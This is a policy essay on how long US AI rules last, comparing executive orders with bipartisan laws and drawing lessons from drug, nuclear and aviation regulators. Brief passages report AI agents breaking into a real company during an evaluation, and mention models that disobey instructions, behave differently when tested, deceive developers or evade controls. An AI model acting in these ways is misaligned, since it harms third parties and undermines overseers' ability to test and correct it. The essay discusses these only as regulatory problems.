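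Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied survival analysis to the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She found that both an order's features and the later political climate affected how long it lasted. For example, orders issued under divided government were more likely to survive. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower attributes the durability of orders made during conflict between the branches to "higher quality and consensus".

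So under divided government, orders tend to last longer but laws tend to be shorter-lived. This may be because a president doesn't need the other party's votes to issue an order. He only has to avoid provoking Congress, so he may leave out the most contentious parts, which gives his successor less to object to. If this is right, an AI order that Trump signs in 2027, with Democrats running both chambers, could outlast one he signed while Republicans controlled them.

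Some orders have effects that a successor can't easily undo, because they give away, move or set aside government property or people. In 2015, for example, Obama recalled some military equipment from local police forces, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the military had scrapped much of the equipment. Presidents revoked 21% of orders with such effects and 30% of the rest.

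Orders like this made up most executive orders until the early 1950s, but have made up about one in five since the Reagan years.

Biden's reporting rule was easy to undo because it depended on companies sending new reports. Once they no longer had to, the government stopped learning about new models this way, though it kept the information it already had. An order to build secure testing laboratories or hire specialists on long contracts would have more lasting effects. A later president who opposed the work could still close the laboratories, but would first have to decide what to do with the buildings and staff.

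### Would these laws have lasted anyway?

Laws that win support from both parties may last because they were already uncontroversial. The National AI Initiative Act imposes no requirements on AI developers, so few people have a reason to repeal it. Its survival is weak evidence of how long a bipartisan law would last if it let the government suspend a valuable model.

Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* gives a related reason for caution. Interest groups powerful enough to get a law through Congress can still defend it years later, while weaker groups have to settle for an executive order and later lose it. Laws would therefore last longer than orders even if the legal difference between them had no effect.

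Foster doesn't deny that laws are harder to reverse. He relies on a mathematical model and a case study, so he doesn't estimate how much of the difference comes from group power. But his argument implies that Congress can't make a weak coalition strong just by writing its policy into law.

An executive action can create the group that later defends it. Under Obama, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to spend resources enforcing federal cannabis law where states had legalised the drug. Jeff Sessions, Trump's first attorney general, opposed legalisation and rescinded the policy in January 2018. Yet two years later there was no sign that federal enforcement had resumed. By then the legal cannabis industry had grown, which made a crackdown politically riskier.

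By contrast, the rule barring federal money for foreign groups that promote or provide abortion has not built up this kind of support. Since Reagan, Republican presidents have imposed it and Democratic presidents have removed it.

AI safety policy may or may not last. The testing agreements with developers survived partly because companies found them useful. Licensed auditors might likewise become an industry that lobbies to keep audits. That would make the policy more durable, but because auditors would profit from the requirement, they would defend it whether or not it made models safer.

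State referendums are a better test of whether passing a policy has lasting effects. A proposal that gets 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that gets 49.5%, so comparing them removes most of the difference between easy and hard cases. Among close referendums since 1900, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed at first.

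The main reason seems to be that people stop paying attention after a vote, so whatever is in place tends to stay. Policies likely to attract more interest after the vote persisted less. Frontier AI will probably stay in the news, so policies on it are less likely to last through inattention. The referendum evidence shows that winning a vote matters, but it doesn't compare bipartisan policies with partisan ones, so it doesn't show that a policy needs support from both parties to last.

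### The case for seeking support from both parties

Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, and Dean Ball, who advised Trump, argue in *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that both parties can support some clear steps. They call for tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits of frontier models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). They write that they "disagree on plenty" but that the national security risks deserve a bipartisan response.

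Buchanan and Ball wanted quick agreement and complained that Washington lacked urgency. Seven months later, the chip controls are close to becoming law but the audits are not.

Agreement could also make a policy work better while it is in force. A company has little reason to build an expensive audit system for a rule it expects the next president to cancel. An engineer may hesitate to leave a well-paid job for a government office that could close after an election. A statute can still go unenforced, as the FRONTIER Act's verification requirement would if the Commerce Department licensed nobody. But Congress and the courts can press officials to carry out a law in ways they can't after a president revokes an order.

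Some safety advocates also think that acting through one party turns the other against AI safety. They criticise colleagues who focused on persuading the Biden administration to issue Executive Order 14110. An executive order, unlike a bill, cannot have sponsors from both parties, and this one gave Republicans a reason to see AI safety as a Biden policy. The critics add that the order could not stop a dangerous release, so reducing the risk much would have required further laws, which the order may have made harder to pass.

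They recommend supporting only bills with sponsors from both parties, and having a draft bill ready in case a crisis makes Congress willing to act. Having the draft ready would also help prevent rushed legislation, since members could do most of the deliberating before the crisis.

Other advocates reply that in 2023 Congress seemed unlikely to act soon, and that Biden's order made safety testing seem normal. Later events suggest that any backlash was limited. Republicans have sponsored the FRONTIER Act and a bill for mandatory federal tests, and the Trump administration kept the testing institute. Nobody can know whether Republicans would have moved sooner without the order.

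### The case against waiting

A bill usually has to change to attract a second party. Brad Carson, who co-founded an Anthropic-backed political group that campaigns for AI regulation, expects compromises on two questions, according to Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington*. One is how easily the government could shut down a dangerous model. The other is whether a bill should cover only the most serious dangers or also issues like legal liability and children's use of chatbots.

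Someone concerned mainly with frontier risks would lose little from the second compromise but could lose a great deal from the first. Audits and reports help only if someone then fixes the problems they find or stops the model.

Small concessions can matter as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's incident-reporting law did not apply because, as Hindustan Times explains, it excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke. Developers should be free to test models for bad behaviour, but in this case the exception also covered an attack on a real company.

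Supporters of compromise reply that Congress can start with a weak law and strengthen it later. This is plausible, since research on amendments finds that Congress does revisit laws passed by mixed coalitions. But the plan works better if states can fill the gaps in the meantime. If the first law is weak and blocks stronger state rules, developers have less reason to accept a stronger federal law.

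Durability also has a drawback, because a law can stay the same while the world changes. Political scientists call this policy drift, which Galvin and Hacker define as a change in a policy's results because nobody updates its rules. For example, Congress did not link the federal minimum wage to inflation, so it buys less every year unless Congress raises it. The FRONTIER Act's computation threshold could drift in the same way, since officials could not lower it.

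When a law stays the same while AI changes, the side that wants less regulation benefits, because it can win by blocking updates. A durable AI law would therefore need a way to adjust without a new vote in Congress. For example, it could let an agency lower the size threshold for regulated models when smaller models become dangerous. Some legislators would see that as giving officials too much power, which would make the bill harder to pass.

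Waiting for both parties also gives the less willing side a veto. If Democrats promise to pass only a bill that many Republicans support, Republicans who are content with no law can keep asking for more concessions. Some evidence suggests that party loyalty has become a weaker obstacle. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke at the same rally on AI in September 2026, and The Business Times' *Why Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon are agreeing on AI* says the debate no longer divides neatly by party. But it adds that legislation remains stuck, so agreement between activists has not yet removed the veto.

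In 2027 and 2028 the veto is largely unavoidable, because Democrats can't pass an AI law without Republican votes. To act alone, they would have to wait until at least January 2029, win the presidency, and either reach 60 Senate seats or weaken the filibuster. So the one-party route is probably slower for Democrats in Congress. The quick one-party options are executive orders from Trump and action by state governments.

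### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple model can show how strength, delay and durability trade off against each other. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a measure provides protection of strength *s* in each year that it is in force, where 1 is the strength of the measure its supporters would write alone. It starts after a delay of *d* years and then faces a constant rate of reversal, *h*. The chance that it is still in force *t* years after it starts is e^(−ht). Adding up the expected protection until year *T* gives:

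Value = s(1 − e^(−h(T − d)))/h

The formula applies once the measure starts, and before then the value is zero. A value of 1 equals one year of full-strength protection.

A one-party measure might start at once at full strength (*s* = 1, *d* = 0) but have a high reversal rate (*h* = 0.5). It would have about a 39% chance of ending in any year and last two years on average. A two-party law might be weaker (*s* = 0.6) and take 18 months to pass (*d* = 1.5), but be much harder to reverse (*h* = 0.05). It would have about a 5% chance of ending in any year and last 20 years on average.

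| Time horizon | Value of one-party measure | Value of two-party law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.26 | 0.30 |
| 5 years | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| 10 years | 1.99 | 4.15 |

The two-party law overtakes the one-party measure after about 4.8 years, which would be autumn 2031 if counted from January 2027. On these numbers, someone who expects the greatest danger before then should prefer the one-party measure, and someone who expects it later should prefer the two-party law. Experts disagree widely about how fast AI will advance, so two people could accept every number in the example and still reach opposite conclusions.

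The result also depends on the reversal rate. At a rate of 0.04, which is closer to the average executive order's record, the one-party measure would score 8.2 after ten years and beat the two-party law over every horizon. That rate is probably too low for a rule that powerful companies dislike, but 0.5 may be too high for an order that helps government scientists test models with the companies' consent.

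The most important omission is that a two-party law may never pass. Howell, Adler and colleagues, in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, sorted all 17,663 public laws from those years by importance and found that Congress passed fewer landmark laws under divided government. The effect may be modest. In the Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns*, the political scientist Benjamin Schneer puts the loss at only a few landmark laws each term. But even in a productive Congress, most proposals for major laws fail.

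If the two-party law has a 50% chance of passing, its expected value halves and it overtakes the one-party measure only after about 9.5 years. Waiting is the better choice over ten years only if the law has at least a 48% chance of passing, and over five years only if it has at least a 95% chance.

The example also treats the two measures as alternatives, but a government could adopt the one-party measure now and replace it if Congress passes the law. If the law is certain to pass after 18 months, doing both is worth 5.21 over ten years, compared with 4.15 for waiting. However, adopting the one-party measure first could cause a backlash that makes the law less likely to pass.

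On the same numbers, if the law would certainly pass without the early measure, acting first is a mistake only when the backlash cuts the law's chance of passing below about 67%. If the law had only a 50% chance anyway, the backlash would have to cut that to about 3%. So fear of backlash is a good reason to wait when a deal is close, but not when talks have stalled.

The constant reversal rate is unrealistic too. Presidents rarely revoke their own orders, so the risk jumps when a new president takes office. An order signed in January 2027 would probably be safe until January 2029, when the risk of reversal would be greatest. A law's risk also varies with elections, court rulings and whether the governing party is united.

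Finally, the formula gives every year the same weight. If frontier models are fairly safe until 2030 and dangerous afterwards, a measure that ends in 2029 will have done little beyond giving the people who ran it some experience. If a catastrophe could happen in 2028, a law that takes effect in 2029 will be too late to prevent it, however long the law lasts.

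## How well have expert regulators handled drugs, reactors and aircraft?

Expert regulators have probably prevented many deaths from drugs, reactors and aircraft, but they have also made serious mistakes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can each keep a product off the market until its maker shows that it meets federal standards. No federal agency has that power over frontier AI.

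Each agency can err by approving something dangerous or by blocking something useful. Delay is harder to notice than a plane crash, because people rarely know that a drug they couldn't get would have saved them. So the public record probably understates the harm from excessive caution.

### The Food and Drug Administration

The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, and no company may sell a new drug in the United States without its approval. Congress built up this power after two disasters. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, killing more than 100 people (Philipson and Sun, 2007, *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*). A law passed the next year required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could start selling it if the FDA did not object within a set period of at most 180 days.

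The other disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that damages fetuses. It was one of the first drugs Frances Kelsey reviewed as a new FDA medical officer, and Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the review period. While she waited, doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects.

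Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Researchers attributed 17 cases to its use in the United States, where about 20,000 patients had received it in a loosely supervised trial. The FDA's refusal to approve the drug is its clearest success, but it came before Congress gave the agency most of its modern powers. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, needed only the authority to refuse approval and enough expertise to see what was missing from the application.

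Congress strengthened the FDA anyway with the 1962 Kefauver-Harris amendments, which barred drugs from the market without the agency's explicit approval. According to FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, companies also had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug worked. The agency also gained control over how companies tested drugs on people.

A drug company now starts with laboratory and animal studies, then asks the FDA for permission to begin human trials. In Phase I, the company usually gives the drug to 20 to 80 healthy volunteers to check its safety. In Phase II, it gives the drug to 100 to 130 patients to look for signs that it works and find the right dose. In Phase III, it enrols more than 1,000 patients to test more reliably whether the drug works and look for rarer side effects. FDA scientists then review the results, and in difficult cases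 they ask outside experts to vote, though the agency can overrule them. The FDA must also approve the label and can withdraw a drug if problems appear later.

Philipson and Sun estimate that human trials and approval take 6.6 to 13 years. Only 8% of the drugs that companies ask to test on people eventually win approval, but 90% of those that reach the final application do. Most weak drugs fail before the FDA has to reject them, so its influence comes mainly from the tests it requires.

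### What did the 1962 drug law cost?

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that the amendments did patients more harm than good. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using earlier data on prescriptions and spending on doctors, he predicted that about 41 a year would have appeared without the amendments, and he blamed them for the whole shortfall.

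Peltzman then checked whether the missing drugs were bad ones. The American Medical Association's evaluations questioned the value of 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960 to 1962, compared with nine of 94 from 1964 to 1970. That suggests the FDA screened out some poor drugs. But he estimated that the savings were small compared with the benefits patients lost, and he likened the overall harm to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

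His estimate leaves out the law's effects on safety, which he treated elsewhere, so it doesn't count any benefit from the amendments keeping another drug like thalidomide off the market.

In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas also objected that he had attributed the entire decline to regulation. Scientists might have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious even without a new law. To separate these causes, the paper compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain.

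They concluded that regulation had multiplied the cost of developing each new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3. This estimate is better than Peltzman's because it allows for a worldwide slowdown, but it still implies a large cost. They also found little support for the FDA's claim that only unimportant drugs had disappeared.

### Did faster drug reviews cost lives?

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. The agency now aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six, and it can still reject them. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the fall to the fee laws.

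*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimates that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper bound on the harm, it assumes that faster review caused all the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. That loss was about 56,000 years of life, less than a third of the low estimate of the gain.

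But the deadlines may have made some decisions worse. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems later. The FDA pointed out errors in an earlier version of the research. In the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

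Difficult cases may take reviewers longer, which would explain part of the gap. But Carpenter and colleagues found that the bunching tracked the legal deadlines, so case difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Another study found a similar problem with informal deadlines. In a summary for the Cato Institute, its researchers estimated that rushed approvals at the end of months and years caused 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year.

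Both sets of findings can be true. Giving the FDA money for more reviewers seems to have saved many lives on balance, while fixed deadlines may have led it to approve some drugs too soon. Congress could keep the funding and make the deadlines more flexible.

### Vioxx, aducanumab and the FDA's reputation

The painkiller Vioxx is probably the FDA's clearest failure. The agency approved it in 1999, close to a deadline, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. In 2000 a large trial found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller. The FDA could not order a new warning, so it negotiated one with the manufacturer, Merck, until 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after another trial confirmed the danger.

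David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Thalidomide's injuries were so unusual that individual doctors noticed them, but heart attacks are common, and researchers could detect the extra ones only by comparing large groups. Congress responded in 2007 by letting the FDA order label changes and further studies after approval.

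The agency's approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, raised a different concern. Only one of two large trials suggested a benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 because it reduced a protein in the brain that might be linked to the disease, and three advisers resigned.

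Congressional investigators later found that FDA officials had worked unusually closely with the manufacturer, Biogen. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, largely refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and several hospitals declined to give it to patients. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

Daniel Carpenter, who led the research on deadlines, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that much of the FDA's power comes from its reputation among doctors, companies, politicians and the public. Companies often do more than the law requires because they will need the FDA's approval for their next drug. The aducanumab approval fits his account because the FDA still had its legal authority, but doctors and insurers didn't trust its decision.

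Nobody has produced a convincing total of the FDA's costs and benefits since 1962. Philipson and Sun joke that the agency would reject a drug backed by as little evidence as there is for the agency's own performance.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Until the mid-1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought it neglected safety to help the industry grow. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave its safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and moved most of its other work to an energy agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

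No more than three of the NRC's five commissioners may belong to one party. A company needs an NRC licence to build or run a commercial reactor, and the NRC can fine an operator or order a plant to shut down.

An applicant submits a detailed safety analysis, and the NRC's engineers check the design, ask for missing evidence and write a safety evaluation. Separate teams study the environmental effects. An independent committee of specialists reviews the safety case, and people with a stake in the project can request a hearing. The commission or its staff then decides on the licence. Some companies get separate permits to build and operate, while others apply for a combined licence. Once a plant opens, NRC inspectors work there full time.

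The NRC's clearest success is its safety record since March 1979, when a stuck valve and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Most studies found no measurable effect on public health. After the accident, the NRC demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans, and the industry founded its own institute to inspect plants. No American power reactor has melted down since. Plants' output has also risen, from less than 60% of its potential around 1980 to about 90% in recent decades.

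American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years (counting each reactor separately) without a meltdown since Three Mile Island. But that record is too short to show that they meet the NRC's goal of less than one case of serious core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. If meltdowns happen independently at a constant rate, the record shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 1,500 reactor-years.

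The NRC therefore studies smaller failures, such as a broken pump or a loss of outside power, and calculates how close each came to damaging a core. This gives it far more evidence than meltdowns alone would.

The most alarming American case since 1979 was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in parts on top of the reactor and drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The operator objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel, so only a lining less than a centimetre thick was holding in the high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's wish to limit the operator's financial losses had strongly influenced its decision to allow the delay.

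The NRC's engineers had correctly identified the danger and had the power to act on it, but their managers failed to use that power when closing the plant would have been expensive.

### Did regulation stop America building reactors?

After the late 1970s, American companies did not start building a new power reactor for more than 30 years. Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission blame its rules, which often changed during construction and forced builders to redo finished work. Delays were especially costly when interest rates were high, because companies were paying interest on billions of dollars in loans before the plants could sell any electricity.

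The timing suggests that regulation was only part of the reason orders for new reactors collapsed. Orders peaked in 1973 and had already collapsed by 1975, the year the NRC opened. Electricity demand was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities had ordered more plants than they needed. But the Atomic Energy Commission had tightened some rules before the NRC opened, so the timing doesn't show how much regulation mattered.

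In a 2020 article in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues broke down the rising cost of American nuclear plants. Supervision, engineering and other costs outside the reactor hardware accounted for over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings, which are meant to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. But strict rules can also create more work for supervisors and engineers, so the categories overlap.

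The two reactors that ended the long gap, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate. The builders had started before finishing the detailed design, and the main contractor went bankrupt. Faster licensing would not have prevented those problems.

Licensing can still be a heavy burden for a small company with a new design. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, says it spent over $500 million preparing an application. NRC staff then took about three and a half years to review it.

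The benefits of nuclear regulation are hard to compare with its costs because the accidents it prevents are rare. The American Action Forum, a centre-right research group that favours lighter regulation, estimated in 2017 that regulation cost the average nuclear plant about $60 million a year. At that rate, regulating the more than 50 plants now operating would cost about $3 billion a year. In 2016 Japan's government expected the Fukushima disaster to cost about $190 billion. On these figures, regulation would pay for itself if it prevented one accident of that size in the United States about every 60 years.

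This comparison leaves out the nuclear plants that regulation may have prevented. Coal plants often supplied the electricity instead, and air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. If regulation prevented even a modest number of reactors, the additional deaths could offset much of its safety benefit. The size of that effect depends on how much regulation contributed to the halt in construction, which is still disputed.

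### How politicians changed the NRC

By 2024 many members of both parties thought the NRC was too slow. Republicans had long supported nuclear power, and more Democrats had come to see it as a source of low-carbon electricity. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act by 393 votes to 13 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate, and Biden signed it in July 2024.

The act cut fees for companies developing advanced reactors, made it easier for the NRC to hire specialists and set faster schedules for some applications. It also required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Congress corrected what it saw as excessive caution but left the safety judgement on each reactor to the commission. The vote shows that both parties can agree to change a technical regulator, though most of the industry wanted this change.

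Trump went further in May 2025, ordering the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk of cancer. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a reason, although the law allows a president to remove commissioners only for causes such as neglect of duty.

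Supporters of the order can argue that the NRC had room to speed up, since in December 2025 its staff finished the safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming well ahead of the original schedule. But the FDA's experience suggests that fixed deadlines can make some decisions worse. A bad decision about a reactor could also take much longer to show up than one about a drug, because most new reactors will run for years without needing their emergency systems.

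### The Federal Aviation Administration

The FAA regulates aircraft, airlines and pilots, and runs air traffic control. A manufacturer needs FAA approval for the design of each new type of airliner, the factory's quality system and every finished plane. The FAA can ground a whole fleet. It also had a legal duty to promote air travel until 1996, when Congress removed that duty after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people.

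Certification begins when the manufacturer and the FAA agree which safety standards apply to a design and how the company will prove that the plane meets them. The company then provides calculations, laboratory results and flight tests. FAA engineers, or company employees authorised to act for the FAA, check that the plane meets each requirement. A new version of an older plane needs only an amended certificate, and some of its parts can follow older standards. Airlines report defects once they are flying the plane, and the FAA can order repairs.

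Flying has become very safe. MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, and one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person.

The FAA deserves only part of the credit. Manufacturers built better engines and navigation equipment, and airlines improved pilot training. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency, investigates crashes and can criticise the FAA publicly. Pilots can report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, so the industry learns from many non-fatal errors.

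Reports help only when someone acts on them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter hit an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and commercial planes had come dangerously close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The FAA had the data but had not used it to fix the helicopter route.

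No reliable estimate compares the costs and benefits of all FAA safety regulation, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. American airlines board about a billion passengers a year. At the worldwide death rate of the 1970s, that many boardings would lead to roughly 2,860 deaths, compared with 73 at the recent rate. If the FAA were responsible for a tenth of the difference, it would save about 280 lives a year. The Transportation Department values preventing a death at over $13 million, so the benefit would be more than $3.6 billion a year, about twice the budget of the FAA's safety office.

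The one-tenth figure is an assumption, American airlines were already safer than the world average in the 1970s, and the calculation omits the industry's compliance costs. But the FAA would need only a small effect on the accident rate to justify its own budget.

### How the FAA missed the danger in the 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The FAA had certified the model in March 2017.

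Boeing had fitted larger engines to a design from the 1960s, and these could push the plane's nose up in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. When that sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had removed references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, which helped it avoid having to offer expensive simulator training.

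The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees. It has long delegated such work, since it could never employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and company engineers often know a new system best. But these engineers were checking their employer's work, and Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model.

By November 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure.

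FAA engineers also did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, the inspector general found. Boeing had designed MCAS to work only in rare high-speed conditions, then extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail much further. Boeing assumed pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds, but one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

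After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the Boeing 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second MAX crashed about three months after that analysis. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after many other countries had done so.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and blamed regulatory capture. It also attributed the disaster to production pressure, faulty assumptions and a "culture of concealment" at Boeing, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report, but the nonpartisan inspector general confirmed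 many of its factual findings.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had followed the rules, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took as evidence that the rules were inadequate. But an expert panel appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system was effective overall and that the agency should keep delegating work to companies. The panel's view has some support, since delegation was also common while flying was becoming much safer. However, delegation works only if the FAA keeps enough engineers to recognise which of a company's decisions it needs to check itself.

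### Did the 2020 aviation reform work?

Congress changed the certification system in December 2020 with support from both parties. The FAA must now approve the Boeing employees who act on its behalf and assign its own specialists to advise them. It must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about critical new features before delegating their certification. Companies must tell the FAA about systems such as MCAS that can override a pilot, and they can be fined for pressuring employees who do certification work.

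The law also required modern cockpit warning systems on planes certified after December 2022. Boeing missed that deadline for two new versions of the MAX, so Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. The exemption may have been reasonable, since pilots switching between different cockpits can make mistakes, but it also shows how hard it is to hold the country's only major airliner manufacturer to a deadline.

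On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a new MAX flown by Alaska Airlines about 16,000 feet above Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to repair nearby rivets and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and said the FAA had failed to deal properly with repeated problems in Boeing's record-keeping.

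The 2020 law focused on how the FAA approves designs, but the door plug failed because of bad factory work. The door plug failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the new certification rules work, but it shows that fixing the cause of one failure may leave a different part of the system exposed.

The FAA reacted much faster this time. It grounded similar planes within a day, inspected Boeing's factories and barred the company from making more than 38 MAX planes a month, a limit it did not raise until October 2025. The limit gave Boeing a direct financial reason to improve its work, which a small fine would not have done.

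### Which conditions for success does frontier AI meet?

The three agencies did best when failures were measurable, feedback was frequent, their own staff understood the technology, and they were able and willing to refuse approval. Frontier AI only partly meets the first two conditions. The government has some of the necessary expertise but no general power to block a model's release.

| Condition | Drugs | Reactors | Aircraft | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
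|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable failures | Yes in trials, but harder after approval | Yes for equipment faults | Yes | Partly: easier for hacking than for loss of control |
| Frequent feedback | Yes, though some harms take years to appear | Yes for small faults, no for meltdowns | Yes | Yes for everyday faults, no for catastrophes |
| In-house skill | Strong | Strong | Strong but stretched | Some, on a small scale |
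| Power to say no | Yes | Yes | Yes | No general power over releases |

Researchers can measure some of what frontier models do, such as how many software flaws a model finds or how often it disobeys instructions in a test. But they have no equivalent of a Phase III trial for the chance that a model will escape human control, partly because they can't let the harm happen to see how often it occurs. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

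The many millions of people who use frontier AI provide plenty of feedback, but most of it concerns ordinary errors. A model could handle everyday requests well for years and still be useful to someone planning a biological attack. Nuclear power is the closest comparison. The NRC learns about meltdowns by studying small failures that might have led to one, and a frontier AI regulator could do the same with incidents in which models break into other computers or evade their developers' controls.

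The NRC has two advantages that a frontier AI regulator would lack. Engineers understand the main ways a reactor can melt down, so they can estimate how close a broken pump came to causing a meltdown. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for a model that deceives its developer. Reactor designs also stay in use for decades, while developers often replace a frontier model within a year, which is less time than the NRC took to review NuScale's design.

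A regulator most needs its own specialists when it relies on others to do the checking, as it would under the FRONTIER Act's system of licensed verifiers. The verifiers would be more independent than the Boeing employees who certified the MAX, because they would not work for the developer. But a government office without its own specialists would have trouble noticing what a verifier had missed. CAISI has such specialists, though far fewer than the FDA, NRC or FAA.

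Of these conditions, Congress could supply the power to refuse most quickly, through a single statute. The FRONTIER Act's suspension orders are closer to the FAA's power to ground a plane than to the FDA's power over new drugs, because developers would not need approval before release. Grounding works because the FAA knows where the planes are and airlines obey its orders. If a developer has published a model's weights, or someone has stolen them, an order to stop using the model could come too late.

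## Should experts or elected politicians decide how much AI risk to accept?

Elected politicians should probably decide how much risk from frontier AI the country will accept, and experts should judge whether a particular model stays within that limit. This division works well when experts can measure the risk. But nobody can yet measure the largest risks well, so an expert who calls a model safe may also be deciding how much danger other people should bear.

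### The case for letting experts decide

The argument for giving an expert body the final say has four premises:

1. The facts about frontier models are technical and change quickly.
2. Voters can't inspect a model, so they can't tell whether a politician has made a good decision about it.
3. Elections reward politicians for benefits that arrive before the next vote.
4. An expert body with a fixed mandate can make more believable promises, because its leaders don't have to win elections.

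If all four are true, such a body should handle frontier risks better than Congress or the president.

The second premise is stronger than it may seem. Christensen, Holst and Molander (2022), in *Expertise, policy-making and democracy*, point out that most people could not check a virologist's claims during the Covid-19 pandemic, even if they read the studies. They could look for signs of competence, such as a job at a respected institute, but knowing which institutes deserve respect also takes some expertise. Voters face the same problem with claims about a frontier model's safeguards.

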